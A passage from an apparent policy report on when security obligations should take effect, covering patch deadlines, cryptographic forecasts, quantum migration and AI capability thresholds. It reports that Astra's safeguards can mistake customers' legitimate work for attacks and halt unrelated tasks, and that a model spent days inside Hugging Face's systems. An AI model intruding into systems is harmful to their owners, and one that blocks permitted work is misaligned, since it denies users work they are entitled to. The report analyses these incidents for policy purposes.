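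The same agencies did better at installing tools that detect intruders. By August 2023, 16 of the 23 reported having them on at least 80% of their computers. Installing a product on each machine is simpler than collecting, storing and managing records from all of them, so an authority that allows two years for each job should expect different results.

Agencies that fell behind were also slow to catch up. GAO told 19 of them to finish the work, and all 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026. That month, after nearly three years of missed targets, the budget office withdrew the old requirements. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes a more risk-based replacement that calls for an updated plan from each agency. A laboratory deciding whether to spend heavily on an SL5 deadline might reasonably wonder whether the requirements will still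 be the same when the date arrives.

### Patches that break things

A patch installed in a hurry can do damage. On 10 May 2022 Microsoft released a Windows update that fixed a flaw listed in CISA's catalogue. Installing it on domain controllers, the servers that check logins for a whole network, could stop people and devices from logging in. Three days later CISA (2022) temporarily removed the flaw from the catalogue. The 2021 rule allowed removal only when a patch did more harm than the flaw it fixed.

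CISA later gave agencies a new date, 22 July. In *Guidance on Applying June Microsoft Patch Tuesday Update for CVE-2022-26925*, it warned that the June update would still break smart-card logins on domain controllers unless administrators changed certain settings. The exemption probably prevented outages, but for ten more weeks agencies had no obligation to fix a flaw that attackers were using. An agency trying to meet a three-day limit might have installed the May update everywhere before CISA granted the exemption.

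Automated patching would make such mistakes bigger. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike had sent the update to its customers without first testing it on a small group, though it was not trying to meet a government deadline. Such testing takes time, and a short remediation window has to allow for it.

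### Key lengths for future years

Encryption is a cleaner test of forecasting because cryptographers often know how much computation an attack needs. An encryption key is a string of bits, and an attacker with no better method has to try every possible key, so each extra bit doubles the work. Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul used this relationship in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (2001) to work out which key lengths would be adequate in each year up to 2050.

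They started from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), an American cipher with 56-bit keys, and assumed that it had been adequate for commercial use until 1982. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, which adds two-thirds of a bit a year, and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, which adds another tenth:

*bits needed = 56 + (year − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10)*

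For 2020 this gives 85.1, so a careful user would have needed 86 bits. This is the same kind of extrapolation as the arrival-date formula for AI, except that the planner picks the year and calculates the level of protection.

Forecasting the security of RSA, a widely used method for exchanging keys and signing documents, required another assumption. An attacker breaks RSA by splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and mathematicians kept finding faster ways to do it. Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better methods would halve the computing work every 18 months, on top of the gains from cheaper computers. On that basis, 1,024-bit RSA keys were adequate only until about 2002.

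Factoring progress was slower. Some delay was to be expected, because the table did not predict the year of a public break. A public project first cracked a DES key in 1997, 15 years after the date Lenstra and Verheul chose as the end of its adequate life. The same delay would have put a public break of 1,024-bit RSA at around 2017, but the public factoring record in 2020 was still 829 bits.

Official dates also moved. In 2005 NIST advised federal agencies to stop relying on 1,024-bit RSA after 2010. In January 2011 it allowed them to keep using these keys for signatures until the end of 2013, though it discouraged this. Nobody is publicly known to have factored a key of that length in those three years, so the extension seems to have done no harm, and agencies that met the original date seem to have spent money on protection a little earlier than they needed to.

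### SHA-1 and its forecast price

The SHA-1 hash function is a better example of a forecast that came true. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and signing a file digitally means signing its fingerprint. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the first is also valid for the second. In 2005 Chinese researchers led by Xiaoyun Wang described a way to find SHA-1 collisions with far less work than its designers intended, though still too much for anyone to demonstrate one publicly at the time.

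The remaining question was how much a collision would cost. In October 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier published *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, which included a forecast by Jesse Walker, a cryptographer at Intel. Walker estimated what the best attack then known would cost on rented servers and assumed that computing would get four times cheaper every three years. Schneier concluded that organised crime could afford a collision by 2018 and a university research project could by 2021.

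| Year | Walker's 2012 forecast | Later estimates by researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 |
| 2017 | About $280,000 (interpolated) | $110,000 to $560,000 for the main stage of the attack |
| 2018 | $173,000 | |
| 2020 | About $69,000 (interpolated) | About $11,000 |
| 2021 | $43,000 | |

A team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI announced the first public collision on 23 February 2017. Its cost was above Walker's trend if the machines were rented immediately, and below it if the renter waited for lower prices. The forecast came this close partly by luck. The attack took nearly nine times as much computation as Walker had assumed, but the team did most of it on graphics chips, which are much cheaper for this work than the ordinary servers in his forecast. By 2020 the price had fallen well below the trend.

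Most of the web was ready for the collision. In November 2013 Microsoft had announced that certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' identities, should stop issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2016. In autumn 2015 some in the industry proposed issuing them for another year, but withdrew the proposal after researchers published the lower estimate shown in the table. Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox began rejecting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017, a few weeks before the collision.

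This deadline was enforced in a way that CISA's and the budget office's deadlines were not. Browsers would show a security warning to anyone visiting a website that kept its old certificate, and a handful of browser makers could impose that on everyone. Websites also had a finished replacement, SHA-2, which NIST had standardised more than a decade earlier.

The web's deadline worked for the certificates that browsers check, but those were a small part of everything that used SHA-1, and other uses continued. In 2016 Mozilla let a certificate company issue a few more SHA-1 certificates for Worldpay, a payment firm whose terminals could not use the newer ones. Days after the 2017 announcement, somebody added the two announced files, which had the same SHA-1 hash, to the WebKit browser project's code repository and broke it, because the storage software relied on SHA-1. NIST has set 31 December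 2030 as the date for ending all remaining federal use of SHA-1.

### Mosca's inequality

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the other methods that now protect most internet traffic. Nobody has built one, but an attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them when the machine exists. The cryptographer Michele Mosca, in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers* (2015), put the problem in one line:

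*x + y > z*

Here *x* is how long the data must stay secret, *y* is how long it takes to move to encryption that a quantum computer cannot break, and *z* is the time until such a computer exists. If the inequality holds, some secrets will leak even if the migration starts today.

Suppose a health ministry starts migrating in January 2027. Its records must stay secret for 10 years, the migration takes 8 years and the quantum computer arrives after 15. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 18 years, three too many. Messages sent from January 2032 until the migration ends in January 2035 will still be sensitive when the machine arrives in January 2042, and anyone who recorded them can read them. To avoid this, the ministry would have to finish migrating in five years. If the machine arrives after only 10 years, everything the ministry sends during the migration will be exposed.

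The AI calculation earlier in the report subtracted only the lead time from the arrival date. Mosca also subtracts the secrecy period, *x*, because encryption can fail retroactively. Most patches do not need this adjustment, since a flaw fixed before anyone attacks it does no harm. For digital signatures, *x* is often close to zero, because a signature that proves who is logging in today need not resist forgery in 2042.

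In 2015 Mosca also estimated a one-in-seven chance that somebody would break 2,048-bit RSA by 2026 and an even chance by 2031. With 2026 nearly over, nobody has publicly done it. His odds made that the likelier outcome, so it is weak evidence of whether the forecast was good. A planner who accepted his odds and considered finishing late nine times as bad as finishing early would have wanted to finish when the chance of a break reached 10%, which was before 2026.

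### Migration dates and a shrinking machine

Governments chose much later dates. In 2022 President Joe Biden set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk to US systems as feasible by 2035. NIST published its first three standards for the new encryption in August 2024. That November it proposed discouraging the most common strengths of the old methods after 2030 and banning all the quantum-vulnerable methods after 2035. The US National Security Agency wanted most new equipment for national security systems to support the new methods from January 2027.

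In March 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to find out where they use vulnerable encryption and make a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. The first stage involves little more than Buch's action plans. The 2031 date matters most for secrets, because finishing in 2035 protects secrets that must last ten years only if no quantum computer can break the old encryption before 2045.

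The lead time explains these dates better than any forecast does. NIST says that past encryption standards took 10 to 20 years to spread fully into use. Over time, researchers lowered their estimates of how large a quantum computer an attacker would need to break 2,048-bit RSA. A widely cited estimate from 2012 was a billion qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå reduced that to 20 million in 2019, with a running time of eight hours. In May 2025, two months after the British dates appeared, Gidney published a method that needs fewer than a million qubits and takes less than a week. Part of the reduction from 2019 comes from letting the machine run longer.

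Such a change can outweigh years of hardware progress. If the largest machines doubled in size every two years (a hypothetical rate), cutting the target by a factor of 20 would let them reach it more than eight years sooner. Existing machines are still far short of the target. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits.

In March 2026 Google set a 2029 deadline for its own migration. The same month, its researchers estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 qubits could break elliptic-curve encryption, a common alternative to RSA, within minutes. Google knows more about quantum hardware than most organizations and controls much of its own software, so it can move faster than a government with thousands of suppliers. Its deadline still puts pressure on organizations that planned for 2035, because data that passes between Google and a slower partner is only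 as safe as the partner's systems.

In his 2025 paper, Gidney did not expect a sufficiently large quantum computer by 2030, but he supported NIST's 2030 and 2035 dates because he did not want security to depend on slow progress. His reasoning supports setting deadlines with a safety margin, and it would still hold if the forecast were off by a good deal.

### Where AI differs from a cipher

The closest parallel with AI is the fall in the estimated size of the quantum computer needed to break encryption. Planners watched the hardware, but researchers lowered the estimate by finding better methods. Similarly, a larger token budget or better supporting software can make an existing AI model more dangerous without new training. In both fields, old systems can also take years to replace.

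Anyone can check that a cryptographic algorithm has been broken. In 2017, researchers published two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint, and a reader could confirm the collision on a laptop in seconds. No comparable demonstration would settle whether an AI model has become dangerous, because a model's success in an attack depends on the target's defences and on how much help the model gets. METR could not settle on a single time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol.

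Walker could forecast the price of a SHA-1 collision because he knew roughly how many operations it required. Nobody has such a number for taking over a defended network or automating AI research, which is why the earlier worked example assumed a round 40 hours. SHA-1 is therefore evidence that people can extrapolate costs well once they know what a task requires, which is still unknown for these AI capabilities.

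Cryptographers can also guard against forecasting errors by using longer keys than they currently need. The standard that succeeded DES has keys of at least 128 bits, a length that Lenstra and Verheul's formula doesn't require until about 2076. With that much margin, a ten-year error in the forecast hardly matters, and the extra bits add almost no computation. A laboratory that is unsure whether it needs SL5 in 2028 or 2038 can't add a margin so easily, because it would have to pay for the buildings and staff in the meantime.

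## Can action wait until a model crosses a capability threshold?

If a safety margin would be expensive, a laboratory could wait for evidence instead. It would promise that if tests show a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will put certain safeguards in place before going further. People who work on AI policy call this an *if-then commitment*. It sets no date, so the safeguards might be due next month, in ten years or never.

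### How the commitment works

METR worked out the idea in early 2023 and has since advised many AI companies on their own versions. METR's policy director, Chris Painter, said in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025) that a company should start by asking which abilities it would be unprepared to handle if its models showed them today.

Painter's first example is a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need strong assurance that the model refuses such requests from customers, and would need to stop thieves from copying the weights. A developer without these protections would stop advancing its models until it had them. If a model could automate AI research, Painter said, the developer might need protection against states.

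By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, and eight state when the company would halt development. The thresholds are mostly described in words. Microsoft, for example, rates a model's dangerous abilities as low, medium, high or critical. It prefers qualitative levels because the science is young and these levels leave room for judgement. xAI and Magic rely more on benchmark scores, which are easier for outsiders to check but a less direct guide to real harm.

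### Why people who disagree about timelines can agree on it

Arguments about AI policy often turn into arguments about how fast AI will improve, which nobody can settle. Painter thinks that if-then commitments avoid this. Suppose one director of a company expects models to be capable of serious attacks next year, and another thinks that is nonsense. Both can vote for the same commitment, because the company never has to act if no model crosses the threshold, and has already decided what to do if one does.

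Painter also says that writing such a policy leads companies to hire more security and safety staff. Managers tend to see the teams that build models as core to the business and security as optional. Once a policy requires a certain security level for the next model, they realise that unfinished security work could delay the product. Painter helps to write these policies, and he gives no figures to support this impression. If he is right, the effect partly answers the worry that companies without a deadline won't prepare.

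### Why it is hard to apply to extreme security

A commitment to protect a model against the most capable states is much harder to carry out. Painter says some protections may not be technically possible today, and that people disagree about how long any company could resist a determined state. A developer could therefore reach the threshold and find that no adequate safeguard exists. Taken literally, its commitment would require it to stop until the necessary research and building were finished.

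The proposed security requirements would also burden small companies more than large ones. Some companies reach the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees. One person told Painter that meeting the requirements might mean stopping research and moving the whole team of 30 to security work.

Testing is another difficulty. To show that it doesn't yet need a safeguard, a company has to show that its model lacks the dangerous ability, usually by giving the model harder and harder tasks until it fails. METR once spent months designing AI research tasks meant to fill an expert's eight-hour day. The models did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter expected models to master even tasks of that length soon, which would leave companies without failures to cite as evidence. He suggested basing some triggers on how much a company uses AI in its own research, or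 on reports of incidents. He also wanted companies to prepare to show that they could control a model that does have the dangerous ability.

A company that stops at a threshold may not make anyone safer if a competitor's model already has the dangerous capability. METR's original proposal made an exception for this case. The company could continue, but it would have to tell the authorities that the risk was already intolerable, press for state intervention and be open with its staff and the public. Painter thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to cross their own thresholds because a competitor had. He most wanted to avoid a company doing so while still claiming to manage the risk adequately.

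### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

In 2026 OpenAI crossed two of its own thresholds for hacking ability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. GPT-5.3-Codex, launched on 5 February, was the first new model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and it did so as a precaution.

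On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for a coming model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal tests had found large advances in programming and hacking. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet them. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without a person directing each step.

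OpenAI therefore acted 25 days before it was sure. It had done something similar in June 2025, when it described new safeguards and security controls as its models approached the High level for biology. Acting on suspicion saves time but leads to more false alarms, and a company under commercial pressure may not want to do it again after the first false alarm.

OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It stopped training meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned run of this type on hold until 28 August. The threshold was only one of the reasons, as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the evidence about Astra and the July break-in at Hugging Face.

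OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes its protections against harmful hacking as much stronger. Only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The safeguards can mistake ordinary customers' legitimate work for an attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that such mistakes can stop long tasks that have nothing to do with security.

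The response took 27 days, from the first warning to the release. This is good evidence that a threshold can make a company act, at least when the safeguards are filters, monitoring and limits on access, all of which OpenAI could add within weeks. If the Critical level had required a shielded building, OpenAI would have had to hold Astra back for years or break its own rule.

The break-in at Hugging Face also suggests that a threshold set at OpenAI's Critical level may be too high. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports that Astra, which OpenAI calls the first model it has placed at Critical, was not involved. A model that OpenAI had not placed at that level had therefore already spent days inside another company's systems.

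### Rules that companies write for themselves

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it, and is most tempted to loosen it when it is about to cross it. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework now that its models were approaching the framework's limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI has good reasons to do this, since the first version dates from December 2023, when nobody had experience with models like Astra.

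Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was one of the eight that METR listed in December 2025 as having conditions for halting development. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with a version that dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate and added a roadmap for safety work. Unlike a threshold, a roadmap lets the company begin slow work without waiting for a test result. But it is a weaker promise, because a company that falls behind its roadmap can keep training. The change also fits Painter's worry about competition, since a pause hurts a company most when its rivals carry on.

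Laws now give these policies some force. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to comply with it, though developers still choose the thresholds. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that several federal bills would require testing before release, but none had become law by late November 2026.

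Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do. METR notes in its comparison that at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so a developer always has a next threshold to prepare for. To know whether it has enough time to prepare, the developer needs an estimate of when its models will reach that threshold.

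### The American threshold that nobody can see

Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, the government sets its own classified threshold for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have crossed it and count as "covered frontier models", according to the Federal Register.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to help operators of important infrastructure strengthen their defences sooner. Participation is voluntary, and nothing in the order may be read as creating a licensing requirement.

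The 30-day period was a political compromise. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Thirty days is enough for government testers to learn a lot about a model and warn the makers of vulnerable software. But it is short for repairs, which take a median of 43 days for flaws in CISA's catalogue. Trusted partners may get longer, because the order doesn't limit how far ahead of the public release they can have access.

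*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agencies finished the scheme by the 1 August deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents. The scheme was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner still could not tell which models the scheme covers. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he calls it a "de facto" licensing system, despite the order's wording.

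Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that there is a reason to keep the test secret, since publishing it would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can detect. But she objects that outsiders cannot find out where the threshold is, how the agencies chose it or whether they apply it consistently. Many security professionals at infrastructure companies will not know either.

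The secrecy also makes the threshold less useful for planning. A power company that needs a year to isolate its control systems would want a year's warning before models can attack them. It can't prepare for a threshold it doesn't know, and by the time it hears that a model has crossed the threshold, that model may be about a month from reaching the first trusted partners.

### How early must an early warning be?

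The power company needs a threshold below the dangerous level. A planner can calculate how far below by counting doublings. If the early-warning threshold is *k* doublings below the dangerous level, models take *k* times the doubling time to get from one to the other. The safeguard is ready in time if

*k × doubling time ≥ lead time + testing delay*

The testing delay is the time between a model crossing the threshold and somebody establishing that it has. It includes any wait for the next scheduled test, the test itself, and the argument about the results.

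Suppose hacking ability doubles every three months and a safeguard takes six months to put in place. Ability doubles twice in those six months, so a threshold at a quarter of the dangerous level leaves just enough time if testing is instant. If testing takes two months, work on the safeguard starts two months after the model crosses the threshold and finishes two months too late. The planner then needs eight months of warning, or about 2.7 doublings, and has to set the threshold at roughly a sixth of the dangerous level.

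In the earlier worked example, a model counted as dangerous once it could complete 40-hour tasks 80% of the time. The early-warning thresholds below assume that level and a testing delay of two months.

| Doubling time | Threshold for a 6-month safeguard | Threshold for a 24-month project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.3 hours | 6 minutes |
| 4 months | 10 hours | 27 minutes |
| 7 months | 18 hours | 3 hours |

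The thresholds for the six-month safeguard are usable. The best model METR had measured in May 2026 managed 3.1 hours, below all three, so a planner in May could have picked one and waited. The same model had already passed all three thresholds for the 24-month project. Work on a project that long would have had to start when models could do only tasks of between a few minutes and three hours, and few people would have accepted that ability as evidence of danger.

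#### The threshold still depends on the trend

The table also shows that choosing an early-warning threshold requires an estimate of the doubling time. The right threshold for the six-month safeguard is almost three times higher with a doubling time of seven months than with one of three months. Adopting thresholds therefore doesn't avoid the argument about how fast AI is progressing.

Misjudging the doubling time matters less for a threshold than for a date, though. Suppose that in May 2026 a team expects doublings every four months, but they take three. If the team sets a date for its defences, the error accumulates over all 3.7 doublings between 3.1 and 40 hours, and the defences are nearly four months late. If it sets a threshold at 10 hours, the error accumulates over only the last two doublings, and the defences are two months late. A threshold also adjusts to a slowdown. If progress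 stops for a year before models reach 10 hours, the work starts a year later without anybody revising the plan.

The calculation assumes smooth growth, but companies release models one at a time, and some, like Claude Mythos Preview, are much better than their predecessors. If a single release gained two doublings, capability could jump from just below a 10-hour threshold to just below the 40-hour level and use up all the warning time at once. Testing models during training would help, because the developer would see part of the rise before the model was finished.

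OpenAI's two levels give a rough idea of how much warning a threshold provides in practice. Just under seven months passed between the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex at High and the confirmation of Astra at Critical. Someone who took the High rating as an early warning and began a six-month safeguard on launch day could have finished it by early August, around the time OpenAI first suspected that Astra was Critical. A two-year project begun the same day would end in February 2028. The levels are defined in words, so nobody can say how many doublings separate them or assume that the next gap will last as long.

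Earlier thresholds also weaken the agreement that Painter describes. His sceptic accepts an if-then commitment because it costs nothing while models are harmless. But if an early-warning threshold triggers the construction of a secure data centre when models can do only half-hour tasks, the money is spent even if the danger never comes. People with different timelines would therefore disagree about thresholds for slow projects much as they would about dates.

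### Should crossing a threshold trigger action automatically?

Sarma and colleagues want governments to have access to models before release, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. But they warn against treating indicators of AI progress as "trip wires" that automatically trigger a response.

Their main evidence is that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks designed to last for years, yet no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. They think a threshold's significance is hard to specify in advance and disputed once a model crosses it. The right response also depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. For example, a new hacking ability matters less if defenders have it too.

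The history does not show that people ignore triggers they have committed to, because nobody had promised to do anything when a model passed a bar exam. OpenAI had made a commitment about the Critical level, and it acted. The point about circumstances is stronger, especially for governments. A company can lift an automatic restriction on access to a new model within a week, but a government would find it much harder to undo a mistaken automatic halt to a type of research.

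Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that start a reassessment. In one of their examples, planners should revise assumptions based on long timelines once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. A reassessment allows for judgement but takes time, and in the early-warning rule that time adds to the testing delay. If a review lasts three months and the doubling time is also three months, the threshold has to be a full doubling lower. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances quickly. Under their approach, agencies can shorten the delay by drawing up possible responses before the review begins.

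### A threshold for automated AI research

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed a threshold for when AI takes over AI research. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the ability to "pace" automated AI development. IFP found "pace" vague and tried to define it precisely.

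Under the proposal, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would consult companies and outside testers and write guidelines. These would set out which automated research activities carry an unacceptable risk and how much human oversight each requires. If a company's research exceeded a threshold, officials would consider ways to move staff and computing power out of that research. Those resources could go into making models safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading the benefits of existing models. IFP points out that AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

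IFP argues, much as Painter does, that a concrete threshold may let both sides agree on a plan when their disagreement about slowing AI research comes from different predictions of how much AI can speed it up. IFP also shares some of the caution of Sarma and colleagues. Crossing the threshold would trigger "consideration" of a response, and neither the government nor the companies would have to follow the guidelines exactly. IFP expects most of the benefit to come from planning together in advance.

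The weak point of waiting for a capability threshold is measurement, because AI companies hold most of the figures and there is no agreement yet on which ones would indicate danger. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and wants CAISI to place its own staff inside AI companies.

Timing is a problem here too, and IFP says it is an open question how long policymakers would have to make a decision if progress stays exponential. In response, IFP would make only the slowdown depend on what models can do. It wants the government to start several slower tasks now, including agreeing on how to protect model weights from theft and testing those protections in a government facility.

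## What other triggers exist, and how can they be combined with dates?

An authority can also tie an obligation to an event that outsiders can see more easily than a model's test results, such as a break-in or the publication of a technical standard. The table compares five such triggers.

| Trigger | What somebody observes | How early it warns | How easy it is to game | Who has used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
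| Training compute above a set amount | The amount of calculation used to train a model | Before the model exists, if the developer reports its plans | Fairly easy, because developers can raise ability in other ways | The European Union; the United States until 2025 |
| Exploited flaw | An attack that uses a particular flaw | After the first victims, before most others | Hard, though victims may not notice an attack | CISA, since 2021 |
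| Serious incident | Damage or a near miss | Usually after the harm | Easy for a company that reports on itself | OpenAI in 2026, alongside a capability threshold |
| Comparable open-weight model | A public release, then a test of the model | On the day criminals can get it | Hard to hide, but people can argue about "comparable" | None of the authorities that set deadlines in summer 2026 |
| Readiness of standards or tools | A published standard or a working product | It gives no warning of danger | Easy for whoever declares them ready | The European Commission, in a proposal that lawmakers changed |

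### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it gives the model's developer extra duties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares this rule with a US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

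A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, so this trigger can warn earlier than any test of the finished model. But it measures a model's inputs rather than its capabilities. Ansari lists four ways to build a very capable model while staying under the limit: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, or letting the finished model do far more computation each time somebody uses it.

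The fourth way needs no extra training. In Ansari's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European limit, might use repeated attempts and longer reasoning to match an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP of training. The factor of 100 is hypothetical, but in Lyptus's cyber tests, a token budget five times as large did more than triple one finished model's time horizon.

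Ansari concludes that compute limits help identify models that deserve a closer look, but are not sufficient alone. For a security deadline, that suggests using compute to decide which developers must run capability tests, and the test results to decide when expensive work begins.

### Exploited flaws and serious incidents

CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws has the longest record of any trigger in the table. An attack on one organisation sets a deadline for every federal agency with the same flaw, and under Directive 26-04 the agency may have only three days to fix it. This works because the same flaw exists on many machines and a patch takes days to install. This trigger would not work for replacing a bank's old software, because most of the damage could happen before the bank finished.

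A serious incident can start a broader response. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies decide in advance which patterns of incidents will automatically lead to tighter access, independent review, more human oversight or suspension. These responses would be more automatic than the reassessments that Sarma and colleagues prefer. Xavier also wants public bodies to review near misses, which could provide a warning before anyone is hurt. Xavier has not tested the framework in practice.

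OpenAI's two-week training pause, partly a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, shows that an incident can make a company act quickly. But an incident can't trigger a rule until someone discovers it. Anthropic found its own three cases only when it searched for them after OpenAI's incident, and the earliest dated from April, so a rule triggered by such incidents would have started about three months late. A company also has a reason not to look very hard if finding an incident would oblige it to stop work.

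Incidents are an especially poor trigger for SL5. The theft of a model's weights is the harm SL5 is meant to prevent, and the victim may never discover it.

### The release of a comparable open-weight model

An open-weight release is a late signal for starting defences, because criminals learn of it at about the same time as everyone else. The first closed model with the same ability gives planners more warning, since it has tended to appear four to seven months earlier. If attackers need two months after the open-weight release to adopt the model, a defence that takes six months to put in place, begun when the closed model launches, would be ready just in time or up to three months early.

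The release is more useful as a signal to change measures. Once anyone can download an equally good model, restricting access to the closed one protects much less and still hinders defenders. An authority could agree in advance to review the restriction when such a model is released.

A law could also try to lengthen the warning time. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, mention an "adaptation buffer", an idea they credit to the policy researcher Helen Toner. In their example, developers would have to wait six months before distributing the weights of their most advanced models. An American law of this kind would be hard to enforce against Chinese companies such as the makers of DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

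### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

O'Keefe and Frazier propose a trigger based on readiness, which they call an "automatability trigger". They suggest that some rules should take effect only when AI can do most of the work of complying with them. The two place themselves on opposite sides of the argument over how strictly to regulate AI, but agree that AI will make many compliance tasks cheaper.

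Their example is an imaginary law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that substantially help an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Today, finding out whether a model gives that much help takes human experts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce decided that an automated test met four conditions:

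- it can determine whether the law covers a given model;
- it is wrong no more than 1% of the time in either direction;
- every affected company can buy it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model;
- it produces a summary that a person can easily check.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer these numbers as placeholders. They argue that such a trigger would cap costs for every company, whereas a compute limit only ensures that the companies paying those costs are rich. Software makers would also know that there will be a market for the tool.

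The main danger, which they acknowledge, is that the harmful ability may arrive before the tool does. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to regulate too late than too early. A backstop date would limit the delay, but some companies would have to comply at the higher price.

The accuracy condition would also be hard to verify. Showing with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models would require it to detect about 300 of them without a miss, and far fewer than 300 such models are available. The Secretary would therefore have to rely on judgement, which would give a government that dislikes the law a way to delay it.

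The idea suits some security measures better than others. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to automate much of cybersecurity, but they note that an AI agent cannot physically guard a data centre or shorten a waiting period fixed by law. A rule requiring companies to monitor their networks could take effect once a cheap tool exists. Delaying a rule that requires shielded walls would help little, because the walls would still take as long to build.

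Legal scholars disagree about how much compliance work will remain for people. An essay in the Network Law Review argues that the EU's AI Act mostly requires work that AI can automate. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the cost to remain.

### Why the EU chose fixed dates

The EU has tried to write a readiness trigger into law. The AI Act places duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in education and hiring. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, by the law firm Kennedys, lists risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity among them. The duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

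By late 2025 the technical standards that companies needed were late, and so were some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed combining a trigger with two backstop dates. The duties would have begun only after the Commission had formally decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. Companies would then have had six months to comply, or twelve for AI in regulated products. If the decision came too late, the duties would have begun anyway on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

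Lawmakers kept the dates and removed the trigger. Under the final law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties begin on those two days. The law attributes the postponement to delays in standards and authorities, but the Commission had given the same reasons for its trigger, so those reasons don't explain why lawmakers preferred fixed dates.

Accounts of the negotiations explain why lawmakers wanted fixed dates. A spokesperson for the Parliament told Out-Law, a legal news service, that lawmakers hoped the dates would be clearer and more predictable. The parliamentary committee had also wanted legal certainty, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed digital omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council both worried that nobody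 would know when the rules would start. Denmark told the Council of the EU that it agreed with "definitive deadlines" but objected to postponing the guidance as well.

The lawmakers gave up the chance of an earlier start. Under the Commission's plan, a decision made as soon as the law was in force could have started the first duties in early 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the backstop would have come first. Companies now have a single start date to prepare for, whereas under the plan the duties could have started at any time within about ten months, with only six months' notice.

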